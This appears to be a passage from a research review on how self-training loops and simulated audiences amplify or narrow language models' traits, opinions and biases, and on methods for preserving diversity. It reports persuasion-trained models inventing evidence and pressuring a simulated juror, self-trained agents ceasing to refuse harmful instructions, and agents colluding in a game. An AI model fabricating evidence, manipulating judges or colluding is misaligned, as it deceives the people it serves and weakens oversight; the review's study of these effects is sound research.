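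An audience's approval differs from its values because people can only judge what they see. One trained model's pitch for a watch case promised "soft and flexible silicone material", a detail missing from the product description. A persona that strongly values honesty might still choose that pitch, because it sees the two messages but not the description. In the radio dilemma, an answer that invents a law requiring landlords to act within a week could also win over every simulated neighbour. Selection would then favour invented details even if everyone in the audience disapproved of inventing them.

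Choosing messages by majority vote can also narrow their range. If 11 of the 20 personas prefer one message and nine prefer the other, SFT on the winner discards the minority's preference. Text feedback keeps the minority's reasons in the training data, but the model still learns to write only the winning message. *Moloch's Bargain* did not measure whether the trained models' messages became more alike, and one round of training would have been a weak test.

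*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the tactics such an audience rewards. The study used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror, who reported a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising that probability.

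With a juror who started at 10%, the average rise produced by the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor went from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six, and nearly every trial contained at least one, compared with 73% of trials when the juror started at 50%. The prosecutor therefore invented evidence more often when the juror was more sceptical.

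The researchers examined 8,800 trials for 42 tactics, 11 of which they counted as misaligned. After adjusting for the strength of each case and the prompt, they found that misrepresentation, pressuring the juror to change its belief, and false evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final belief in the juror. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with a higher final belief. The reward did not distinguish between honest and misaligned tactics, so training could favour whichever worked and was easiest to find. In a separate test, the trained prosecutors had become worse at recognizing invented evidence, so some of the fabrication was probably error rather than deliberate deception.

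Wei and colleagues also tried subtracting points for each misaligned tactic that another model detected. After 200 training steps, this cut such tactics by 57% for the smaller prosecutor and 55% for the 8-billion-parameter one, but they then raised the juror's belief by only 27% and 26% more than they had before training. Prosecutors trained to recognize fabrications became nearly perfect at it, yet used about as many misaligned tactics as those trained on persuasion alone.

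## Experiments that follow traits and opinions over rounds

Most of the evidence on judges comes from a single round of training, or from repeated training in which nobody measured a value. A few experiments have followed a trait or an opinion through several rounds, and their results seem to conflict. Traits that researchers planted in recent models mostly faded or held steady, while a political lean in an old model and a gender gap in a small model grew. Differences in experimental design explain much of this conflict.

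### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments and scored more than 1,000 models. They planted seven traits, one at a time:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- lucky, a superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, meaning praise for whatever the user proposes
- misanthropy, a cynical view of human nature
- misalignment, in the form of reckless financial advice
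- "NVIDIA bear", pessimism about the chipmaker's shares

Sycophancy and misanthropy come close to values in the ordinary sense, while bliss is mostly a style.

To plant a trait, the researchers trained a model on a small set of model-written examples. This seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and practical dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next model. In the standard SFT version, every cycle restarted from the original weights.

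GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, such as what to do about a neighbour who keeps parking in the user's spot. A run counted as amplifying a trait if it scored at least 15 points (out of 100) above the seed model in any cycle from the fourth onward. This rule can produce false positives, because one noisy late score is enough, and it misses any amplification when the seed model already scores above 85.

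### Repeated fine-tuning mostly preserved or lost the trait

With SFT, small changes in the amount of data determined whether the lucky trait grew or faded. It grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later cycle used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 examples for the seed model, it faded almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger batches made the loop steadier. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed about constant, and in one set of runs it lasted 20 cycles without growing. The theory of iterated learning predicts this stability, because more data per round slows a restarted model's return to its original behavior.

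A second experiment imitated future models pretraining on web pages that earlier models wrote. Four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters wrote free-form documents from neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. In the 32-billion-parameter model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or faded with 50.

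Roe and colleagues then repeated SFT runs that had amplified, using the same settings but new random seeds. When they kept the original seed model, 43 of 170 repetitions amplified again: 36 of 60 for hopelessness and 7 of 110 for the other traits. When they retrained the seed model as well, one of 170 amplified, partly because the seed model picks up hopelessness so abruptly. Its score passes 5 after 14 training examples, 40 after 16, and 80 after 18, so a retrained seed model often had almost none of the trait for the loop to amplify. The rate of 43 in 170 is therefore a better measure of how often the loop itself repeats its result. The document runs were somewhat more robust, and several amplified again after the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate.

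When a trait did grow under SFT, the text usually degenerated. The lucky model wrote strings of emojis, and a hopeless one apologized in a loop. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since a developer would notice such a model. Sycophancy is an exception, because the models in which it grew became repetitive but still fluently praised users for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards.

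Hopelessness grew or disappeared in much the same way when each cycle continued training from the previous model's weights. Continued training on documents produced no amplification in a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Preferring the newer model's answers

DPO gave a different result. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the previous model and the rejected ones from the original model. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for one pass over 40 to 160 pairs per cycle, using five values of $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

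Under continued training, the lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Lucky grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Scores in the early cycles were close to the original model's, so a developer who tested the model after one or two cycles would have detected almost no growth. The growth also appeared when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back.

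When every cycle restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

The DPO loss alone doesn't explain why restarting helped so much. Take any two answers, and let $d_j$ be the difference between model $j$ and the original model in the logarithm of the odds between them. If each model trained until it reached the exact minimum of the loss, the differences would follow

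$$d_j = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right) d_{j-1} \;\text{ (continued)}, \qquad d_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\, d_{j-1} \;\text{ (restarted)}$$

$\beta$ was at most 0.4 throughout the experiment, so both versions should amplify the seed model's shift from the original model. Suppose the original model recommends knocking on the neighbour's door in 50% of its answers to the radio dilemma, and the seed model in 60%. With $\beta$ at 0.4, one more cycle would raise this share to about 80% under continued training and 73% under restarted training.

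Real runs stop far short of the minimum. A restarted model has to make the whole change from the original weights with at most a few hundred pairs, while a continued model starts from where the last cycle stopped. Restarting probably worked because each cycle of training was light, and heavier training might weaken the protection. The penalty on drift doesn't limit continued training much, because each cycle uses the previous cycle's model as its reference, so the reference shifts along with the trait.

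### Amplification without narrower wording

Roe and colleagues also measured how varied the continued DPO models' answers were. They used the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text. For each question the model writes $M = 5$ answers, where answer $m$ has $T_m$ tokens and $p_t^{(m)}$ is the probability that the model gave to its $t$-th token. The branching factor is then

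$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T_m}\sum_{t=1}^{T_m} -\log p_t^{(m)}\right)$$

A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would score 2, and a model that always wrote the same text would score 1.

In the lucky runs, the branching factor at first rose with the trait. The text became less predictable while the average moved a long way in one direction, so the trait was amplified without this kind of narrowing. In three runs, all with a weak penalty on drift and at least 120 pairs per cycle, the branching factor dropped sharply after the second or third cycle and the answers became incoherent.

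This is good evidence that amplification can happen without narrowing, but only for wording, since the researchers didn't sort the answers by position. Sentence length also collapsed by the fourth cycle in a run with a fairly healthy coherence score, so one kind of variety was shrinking while another grew.

The DPO result is limited as evidence about judges, because a fixed rule always chose the newer model's answer. Roe and colleagues intended this as a simplified picture of users who always prefer the latest model, and they acknowledge that real users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. A real judge would sometimes pick the older model's answer, which would slow the trait's growth, or consistently dislike the trait, which would reverse it. In the July 2026 forum experiment on gambling and insecure code, which did use judges, values moved in both directions.

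The study is also limited by its small datasets, its use of single questions without follow-up, and its testing of only two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. Twelve questions per trait can't cover all the ways a trait might appear. Roe and colleagues also suspect that their open-ended questions made amplification more likely, since models can express a trait freely when answering them.

### A political lean in GPT-2

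The best-known contrary result comes from an older paper, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They started with GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model, and 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles, had it write a synthetic version of each, trained the next model on the synthetic versions, and continued for ten generations. For each article, the model received the title and then successive 64-token blocks of the real text, and continued each block for 64 tokens. A classifier they had trained on other articles then labelled every synthetic article as left, centre or right.

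Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of the articles GPT-2 wrote were right-leaning and 47.9% were centrist, so about 5% were left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced set raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. It then climbed to 67.6% at the sixth generation and levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35% after fine-tuning, so left-leaning articles must have almost disappeared. On these figures, the articles also became less politically varied, with the entropy of the three labels falling from about 1.4 bits after the first fine-tuning to about 0.9.

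The text was breaking down at the same time. By the tenth generation, one article about immigration policy mostly repeated the words "the president", and the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of leaning right. Labels on such text are weak evidence of opinions, so the rise over the early generations is more reliable than the plateau.

Wang and colleagues argue that bias grows and quality declines for different reasons. When they kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round, text quality held up and the right-leaning share was 41.9% at the tenth round. In a second experiment, they started with only centrist articles and again kept 10% in every round. Quality held up, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, because the real articles had the same lean and couldn't correct it.

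Their second argument concerns neurons, the model's individual units. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weight changes that tracked changes in bias, 1,033 had weight changes that tracked changes in quality, and 389 were in both groups. The researchers take the small overlap as a sign of separate mechanisms. But two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap shows only that the sets are roughly independent, not that each problem has its own neurons.

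They also simulated the loop with plain numbers, using samples so large that chance played almost no part. They weighted each example by the probability the current model gave it. The distribution moved towards the bias of the "pretraining" data and became more peaked with each generation. Without the weighting, it stayed where it was. The weighting squares the distribution and rescales it each round, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would. The simulation shows that a preference for probable answers is enough to cause both effects, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning has such a preference.

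### A gender gap in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied stereotypes about jobs in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short professional biographies written by humans and spread evenly over 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them for five rounds. It wrote either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or by imitating three real examples. The researchers ran both versions with continued and with restarted training.

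To measure bias, the researchers gave the model unseen human biographies and asked it to choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, they took the difference in the model's accuracy between men and women, squared it, and averaged the results over occupations. A higher gap score means the model identifies occupations more accurately for one gender than the other. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test, which was 42.1% at the start.

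| Training | Biographies written from | Gap at start | Highest gap | Gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | First 30 tokens | 13.18 | 20.37 (round 4) | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| Continued | Three examples | 13.18 | 18.82 (round 2) | 13.45 | 24.6% |
| Restarted | First 30 tokens | 13.18 | 18.34 (round 4) | 17.92 | 39.1% |
| Restarted | Three examples | 13.18 | 19.66 (round 4) | 18.90 | 37.3% |

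The gap rose in all four versions. In continued training from 30-token openings, the model's existing gender biases about occupations grew stronger. It became better at recognizing female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear.

The details support a more modest claim. With restarted training from 30-token openings, nearly all of the rise came in the first round, when the gap reached 17.51, and later rounds moved it up and down. This looks like the effect of training on generated text once, with little accumulation. In the continued version with three examples, the gap fell almost to its starting value, but by then the model was scoring at chance on MMLU, so the gap may have shrunk only because the model had become bad at telling occupations apart for everyone. The perplexity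 figures that improved throughout were measured on the data used in each round, so they show that generated text is easy to predict and are weak evidence of the model's quality. The tables have no error bars, and in the version with the largest gap, another test found that the model preferred stereotyped sentences slightly less often at the end than at the start.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably where the trait came from. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the original models barely had; the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, for instance, scored about 2 for hopelessness. GPT-2, by contrast, already wrote nine times as many right-leaning articles as left-leaning ones. Ren and colleagues argued that restarted chains drift towards the model's prior, which would make a planted trait fade and a native one return. The biographies fit this explanation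 less well. Their gender gap was 10.32 before any fine-tuning and 13.18 after training on human text, yet it rose well above both, so the generated biographies must have carried stronger associations than either the original model or the human data.

The way each loop generated its text also matters. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which always gives the same continuation for a given prompt and favours common answers the most. Roe and colleagues sampled their DPO answers at a temperature of 0.8 and Proskurina and colleagues used 0.9, which favours common answers much less. Wang and colleagues also don't make clear whether they trained each new model from the original weights or from the previous model's, which would matter a great deal if they had used DPO.

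Whether a study finds amplification also depends on how it defines the term. The right-leaning share in GPT-2 rose by 13.9 points between the first fine-tuned model and the peak. If the 15-point rule applied to this scale, the study would count as showing no amplification, while the centrist experiment, with a rise of 15.3 points, would narrowly count as amplification. The scales aren't really comparable, but "rare" and "consistent" amplification can describe changes of similar size.

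Some differences may come from software that is easy to overlook. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. For each token it generates, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a researcher sets one random seed for a batch, every text in it gets the same draws, so unrelated texts tend to use the same words at the same positions. If the next round reuses the seed, the draws favor those words again, and the words are now more probable because the model has trained on them.

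Liu and Han ran a restarted loop on StableLM-2-1.6B, using 2,100 texts per round. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique.

| Random seed | Unique sequences at start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all texts, reused every round | 0.981 | 0.152 |
| One seed for all texts, new every round | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| A separate seed per text, reused every round | 0.999 | 0.998 |
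| A separate seed per text, new every round | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Seven of the eight models they tested lost variety this way, and separate seeds kept all seven at 0.98 or above. The effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. They found traces of it in the published data of a peer-reviewed study of model collapse, so some reports of fast collapse may reflect the sampling software more than the training. The effect can't explain the GPT-2 result, because deterministic generation uses no random draws. Their study measured only wording. Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three rounds while their share of unique sequences stayed high.

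### Mixtures of human opinions

The experiments so far started with a trait in the model. Liu and colleagues, who trained on mixtures of two groups' survey answers, controlled the data instead, and this makes it possible to see what one pass of training does to a known majority. They compared groups by party (200 questions), education (156) and religion (104), and reworded the questions they trained on in 25 ways. For each of the eleven mixtures they trained models along five paths:

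- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that favours sampled answers whose reward is above their group's average. The negotiation training of Anantaprayoon and colleagues does the same.

The agreement score is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and second group's majority answer. Amplification means that this score is on the same side of one half as the first group's share of the training answers, but further from one half. For example, a model trained on a 70% Democratic mixture that gives the Democratic majority answer on 80 questions and the Republican one on 20 has an agreement score of 0.8 and an amplification score of 0.1.

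All five paths amplified the majority on questions that the training covered, for every model and every pair of groups. On questions it did not cover, the model's lean followed the mixture between about 30% and 70% and flattened out beyond that range. Amplification was weakest in the two paths that ended with GRPO, especially when DPO came just before it. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has little left to learn from once most sampled answers are the same, because their rewards hardly differ. DPO is not limited in this way, since it always has a preferred and a rejected answer to compare. When the model reasoned before answering, it still learned the lean but stayed close to the proportions in the data.

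A weaker push did not make a lean easier to undo. From some starting points, on the paths that included GRPO, no final mixture of opinions could bring a model back to the middle. A smaller model also picked up a lean when it trained on a leaning model's output for ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions. A developer who removed every contested question from a self-training loop could therefore still carry a lean into the next round if the loop passes text from one model to another.

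The study trained models on opinions from human surveys, never on the models' own answers, so it measures one step that a loop might repeat. If a 60% majority grew to 70% in one round and kept growing at that rate, it would be nearly unanimous after a few rounds. But the planted traits mostly failed to grow under repeated SFT on open-ended answers, so this result, which comes from multiple-choice questions with many rewordings each, may not carry over to that setting.

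### Change driven by task rewards

A self-training loop can also shift a model's behaviour when its rewards have nothing to do with values. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after training on tasks that they or similar systems had generated. In one of these methods, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model trained on self-generated data scored lower on standard safety tests, which measure how often a model refuses harmful requests or avoids harmful output. The researchers also ran the coding method themselves for 200 steps, checked safety every ten steps and found a gradual decline. An agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions before self-training and carried them out afterwards.

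Training did not reward these models for being unsafe. They most likely refused less often because the reward for solving problems did nothing to maintain the habit of refusing. The study's most striking result, a fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%, came from a coding agent whose weights did not change. The agent collected notes on its past work and read them in its prompt.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied this second kind of change. Its agents chose between solving a mathematics problem directly and using a coding tool, which took more resources but was more reliable on hard problems. After each problem, the choice and its reward went into the prompt. The researchers first trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO and GRPO to use the tool. After five easy problems, on which the tool was usually unnecessary, the DPO version's tool use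 on hard problems had fallen from 59.2% to 28.7%, and its accuracy on them from 62.4% to 49.0%. In the GRPO version, tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%.

In a second test, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude, and each saw what the others had done and earned. Collusion paid only if enough agents joined. When two or four were enough, collusion spread over three rounds, even among agents trained against it. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged it. Groups of copies can thus settle on one strategy through imitation alone, and the threshold determines which one. In both tests, the rewards worked against the agents' habits from training, so their initial leanings reversed.

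A model's stated values can be more stable than its behaviour. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions over 54 runs. Three values appeared in the instructions of all six models. GPT-4o kept these values through more than 100 rewrites, and a blind judge could not tell its successive changes apart. The paper warns that stable wording doesn't guarantee stable behaviour.

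### How much of the full loop each study covers

A direct test of value narrowing under simulated social feedback would need simulated people, a judge that uses their reactions to select answers, several rounds of retraining, and a measure of how many value positions the model still expresses. No published experiment appears to include all four.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such an experiment. Its method is meant to stop models from siding with whoever asks for advice. For each conflict that a user describes, a frozen copy of the model names the other people affected. If a researcher wants to let AI write conference reviews, for example, these might be the papers' authors, the conference organizer in charge of the reviews and the researcher's partner. The model in training then writes candidate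 answers. Some are ordinary replies, some take the view of one of the people affected, and some respond to a version of the story told by someone else. The mixture gives the judge different answers to choose between, since the model's ordinary replies mostly side with the user.

The frozen copy classifies each answer as supporting the user or pushing back, and predicts whether each simulated person, including the user, would find that acceptable. Each training pair ranks an answer that everybody accepts above one that anybody vetoes. The model trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO, and the process repeats several times.

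The loop reduced the share of cases in which the models endorsed plans to cause harm from 34.4% to 3.4%. In conflicts where an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the share in which the models judged the user not at fault fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. Simulated social feedback that a model generates itself can therefore counteract a bias as well as reinforce it, provided the prompt asks for viewpoints that the first answer left out.

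The effect of vetoes on variety is harder to guess. Vetoes concern only whether an answer supports the user, so two different ways of pushing back should receive the same votes. In the radio dilemma, "knock on his door first" and "put up with it" both push back against a complaint to the landlord, and the simulated neighbour cannot favour either. That should protect some variety. But an answer that a single person rejects can never win against one that everybody accepts, so a defensible but unpopular position would become steadily rarer. The researchers measured how often the models sided with the user, which doesn't show how many kinds of advice remained.

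The table sets these studies beside earlier ones that cover part of the loop.

| Study | Simulated people | Judge selects answers | Several rounds of retraining | Measure of value variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | No | No, a fixed rule | Yes | No, wording only |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Partly, shares of left, centre and right |
| Proskurina and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No, a gap between genders |
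| Liu and colleagues | No | No, survey answers set the targets | No | No, lean towards one of two groups |
| Shao and colleagues | No | Task success | Yes | No, safety tests |
| Han and colleagues | Eight agents in a game | Game rewards | No, prompts only | No, share choosing each action |
| *When LLMs Modify Themselves* | No | No | No, prompts only | Partly, a list of stated values |
| Atif and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
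| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, siding with the user |
| Sinha and colleagues (simulated New York) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anantaprayoon and colleagues (negotiation) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kovač and colleagues (political tweets) | No | No | Yes | Yes, on one political scale |
| Forum experiment on planted traits, July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, the spread of one trait |

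## Ways to keep the range of values open

Post-training is supposed to narrow a model's behavior in some ways. A developer who trains a model on simulated reactions to a bank robbery wants it to stop explaining how to rob banks, and those answers are no loss. The case for convergence is strongest for norms that people of almost every background share, such as norms against cruelty and deceit. If 5% of a model's answers to a dilemma about an ageing parent recommend secretly emptying the parent's savings account, a training loop that removes them makes the model better, even though the entropy of its answers falls.

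The case for variety applies to questions on which reasonable people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that ordinary preference training fits a model to an average person and treats disagreement as noise. A model that can express only one set of values is of little use to people who don't share them, and meeting several views helps people deliberate. The researchers also compared models with human survey answers before and after alignment, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, where 0 means identical distributions. After alignment, the distance to American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The distance also rose in every other comparison except GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. The researchers urge caution about that result because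 they could not confirm which versions of the model they were comparing.

Sorensen and colleagues separate settled questions from contested ones by defining two kinds of answer, correct and reasonable. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. In the radio dilemma, knocking on the neighbour's door, writing to the landlord and putting up with the noise are all reasonable, but cutting the neighbour's power cable is not. The researchers admit the boundary is hard to draw, and that drawing it too generously creates false balance. Drawing it too tightly is also risky, since large majorities once accepted slavery. It seems wise to treat a question as settled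 only when the case is very clear.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to represent contested values:

- **Overton pluralism**, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, means that the model presents all the reasonable answers.
- **Steerable pluralism** means that the model can faithfully take a particular perspective on request.
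- **Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Entropy mostly measures distributional pluralism. If a researcher gave each reply a single label, a model that always replied "some people would knock, others would write to the landlord, and you could also let it go" would have zero entropy, even though it had lost none of those positions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) warns that a model's output can also stay varied while viewpoints disappear from it. The paper describes the loss of variety as largely helpful for code, where it filters out wrong answers, but harmful for open-ended writing about values.

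Losing steerability is probably worse than having a narrow default, because a user can get around a narrow default by asking for another view. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that one-sided post-training caused both problems. A loop with simulated people is especially vulnerable to losing steerability, since the same model has to give advice and play the neighbour who objects to it. Overton pluralism suits the adviser, while the simulated neighbours need steerable and distributional pluralism. A developer must also decide which population to imitate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating openly whose judgments define success.

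### Adding data instead of replacing it

When each round's answers replace the previous round's, rare positions can disappear by chance. The simplest remedy is to keep the old data and add to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested this on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained each model from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories, and had it write a new dataset of the same size. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Error on held-out original stories rose over the rounds with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. In a third version, the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. Quality still declined, though more slowly than with replacement, so accumulation helped partly because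 it kept the original stories.

The researchers also proved how errors add up in a chain of simple linear models. If the first model's error is 1, the error after $n$ rounds of replacement is $n$. If the data accumulates, it is at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller share of a larger pool, so its random errors matter less. After ten rounds, the error is 10 with replacement and at most 1.55 with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds are run. Neutral copying behaves similarly. In the 60/40 example with 100 answers per round, the expected chance that two answers differ falls from 0.48 to 0.43 in ten rounds with replacement, but stays above 0.47 with accumulation however long the loop runs.

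Accumulation is much less effective at preventing narrowing when a judge favors one choice. Suppose a judge multiplies the odds of knocking by 1.5 in every new batch. After ten rounds, the share of knocking rises from 60% to 99% with replacement. With accumulation, it rises to 76% and keeps rising slowly after that.

Accumulation has other limits:

- Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates faces. With accumulated data it still produced both men and women, but it seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. Minority opinions may be lost in the same way.
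- *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which models trained on accumulated data ended up worse than a model trained only on real data.
- *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. This is compatible with a bounded error, because an error can stay small and still not shrink.

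The original TinyStories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the language experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset but gives little evidence about human text in particular.

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, repeatedly trained eight models on a shared pool of the models' own writing, with fresh excerpts from books and web pages making up a quarter or half of the pool. After five rounds, the models had drifted 20% less with a quarter human text and 42% less with half than they had with none, but in the same direction. Each version ran only once, and the drift was in style, not values. For values, the content of the human text also matters, since balanced news articles held back GPT-2's political lean and centrist ones did not.

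### Training on text from several models

A developer could also spread the self-training loop over several models, so that each one learns from text it would not have written itself. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After training, each copy wrote new text, which they pooled and divided again for the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

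A single model did best at first because it had the most data. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best, and the best number kept rising when the experiment was extended to 20 rounds. When the models were nearly three times as large, 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text lowered perplexity but hardly changed the best number of models.

Hodel and West suggest two reasons. Text from another model can contain something new to the model training on it, and a model with a smaller share of the data also trains less on bad text. The second reason has nothing to do with variety, so the experiment probably overstates what variety alone contributes. Perplexity also can't show whether the group kept more opinions.

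Exchanging text can also make the models more alike. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, trained one Llama model with a billion parameters on science questions and another on school mathematics, with some text in common. For 15 rounds, each model continued training on an equal mix of its original data and text that both models had written. The science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's loss on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0, while each stayed about as good at its own subject. The cosine similarity between their answers to science prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.88, but fell to 0.70 in a control without exchange. A group of models can therefore share rare knowledge and, in doing so, lose the differences that made the exchange useful.

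The eight models in Liu and Han's experiment came from six organizations, and each restarted from its original weights in every round. The researchers varied the share of the shared pool written by one model, Microsoft's Phi-2, from 12.5% (an equal share) to 90%. Raising Phi-2's share did not bring the other models closer to its writing. At 90%, the whole group drifted more slowly and was about two and a half rounds behind after five rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half the pool, the group did not slow down.

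All eight models drifted in the same direction because they shared a sampling setting that penalized repeated words. The penalties cut the rate of common words such as "the" and "of" from 211 to 78 per thousand. Without the penalties, the rate rose. Different models can therefore drift together if the developer runs them with the same settings, and a shared judge could have the same effect on their values.

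The three experiments differ in ways that may explain their results. Vu and colleagues used continued training, so each model's exposure to the other built up in its weights. Liu and Han suspect that a group converges on a dominant model only when influence can build up like this. Hodel and West started from identical copies, which had few differences to lose. None of the three experiments measured values. Still, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* advises developers who want variety to train on text from several differently trained models rather than just one or two.

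### Selecting answers that differ

Other methods change which answers the model learns from. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, worked with a loop much like the one in which Wu and colleagues had found falling variety. Mistral 7B wrote 10 or 50 solutions to each mathematics problem, an answer key sorted them, and the model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with DPO plus an SFT term. DIVE makes two changes. It draws on the solutions from all previous rounds, and it picks varied ones. After choosing one solution at random, it repeatedly adds the solution that makes the selected set $S$ most diverse:

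$$y_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{y}\; \text{Div}(S \cup \{y\})$$

Diversity here means different word sequences or a low average similarity between embeddings. Selecting for diversity alone tended to pick strange, low-quality solutions, so DIVE first removes solutions whose embeddings lie far from the rest.

With 50 solutions per problem, DIVE raised the embedding diversity of correct solutions to school mathematics problems from 0.106 to 0.152 and accuracy from 71.8% to 72.2%. On harder problems, it raised diversity from 0.228 to 0.273 and accuracy from 18.6% to 19.4%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts was correct fell from 60.6% to 58.6%.

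Variety in the model's solutions was hard to recover once it was lost in early rounds. Keeping all earlier solutions preserved more variety than sampling more in later rounds, and it needed only 60 solutions per problem instead of 210. In the ordinary loop, variety fell most on easy problems, which the model already solved reliably. If values behave the same way, opinions will narrow fastest on questions where the model is already one-sided.

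DIVE's filter is risky when applied to values, because defensible minority views often look unusual, as wrong solutions to mathematics problems do. For example, if 48 answers recommend a quiet word with the neighbour about his radio and two argue that he has a right to play it, the filter may remove the two that the method should keep.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, has the model write $n$ answers to a prompt. A classifier trained on human labels compares them in pairs, with $d(y_i, y_j) = 1$ if two answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. An answer's diversity is its average difference from the others, and the method multiplies this by the quality score $r$:

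$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j), \qquad r_{\text{new}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \text{Div}(y_i)$$

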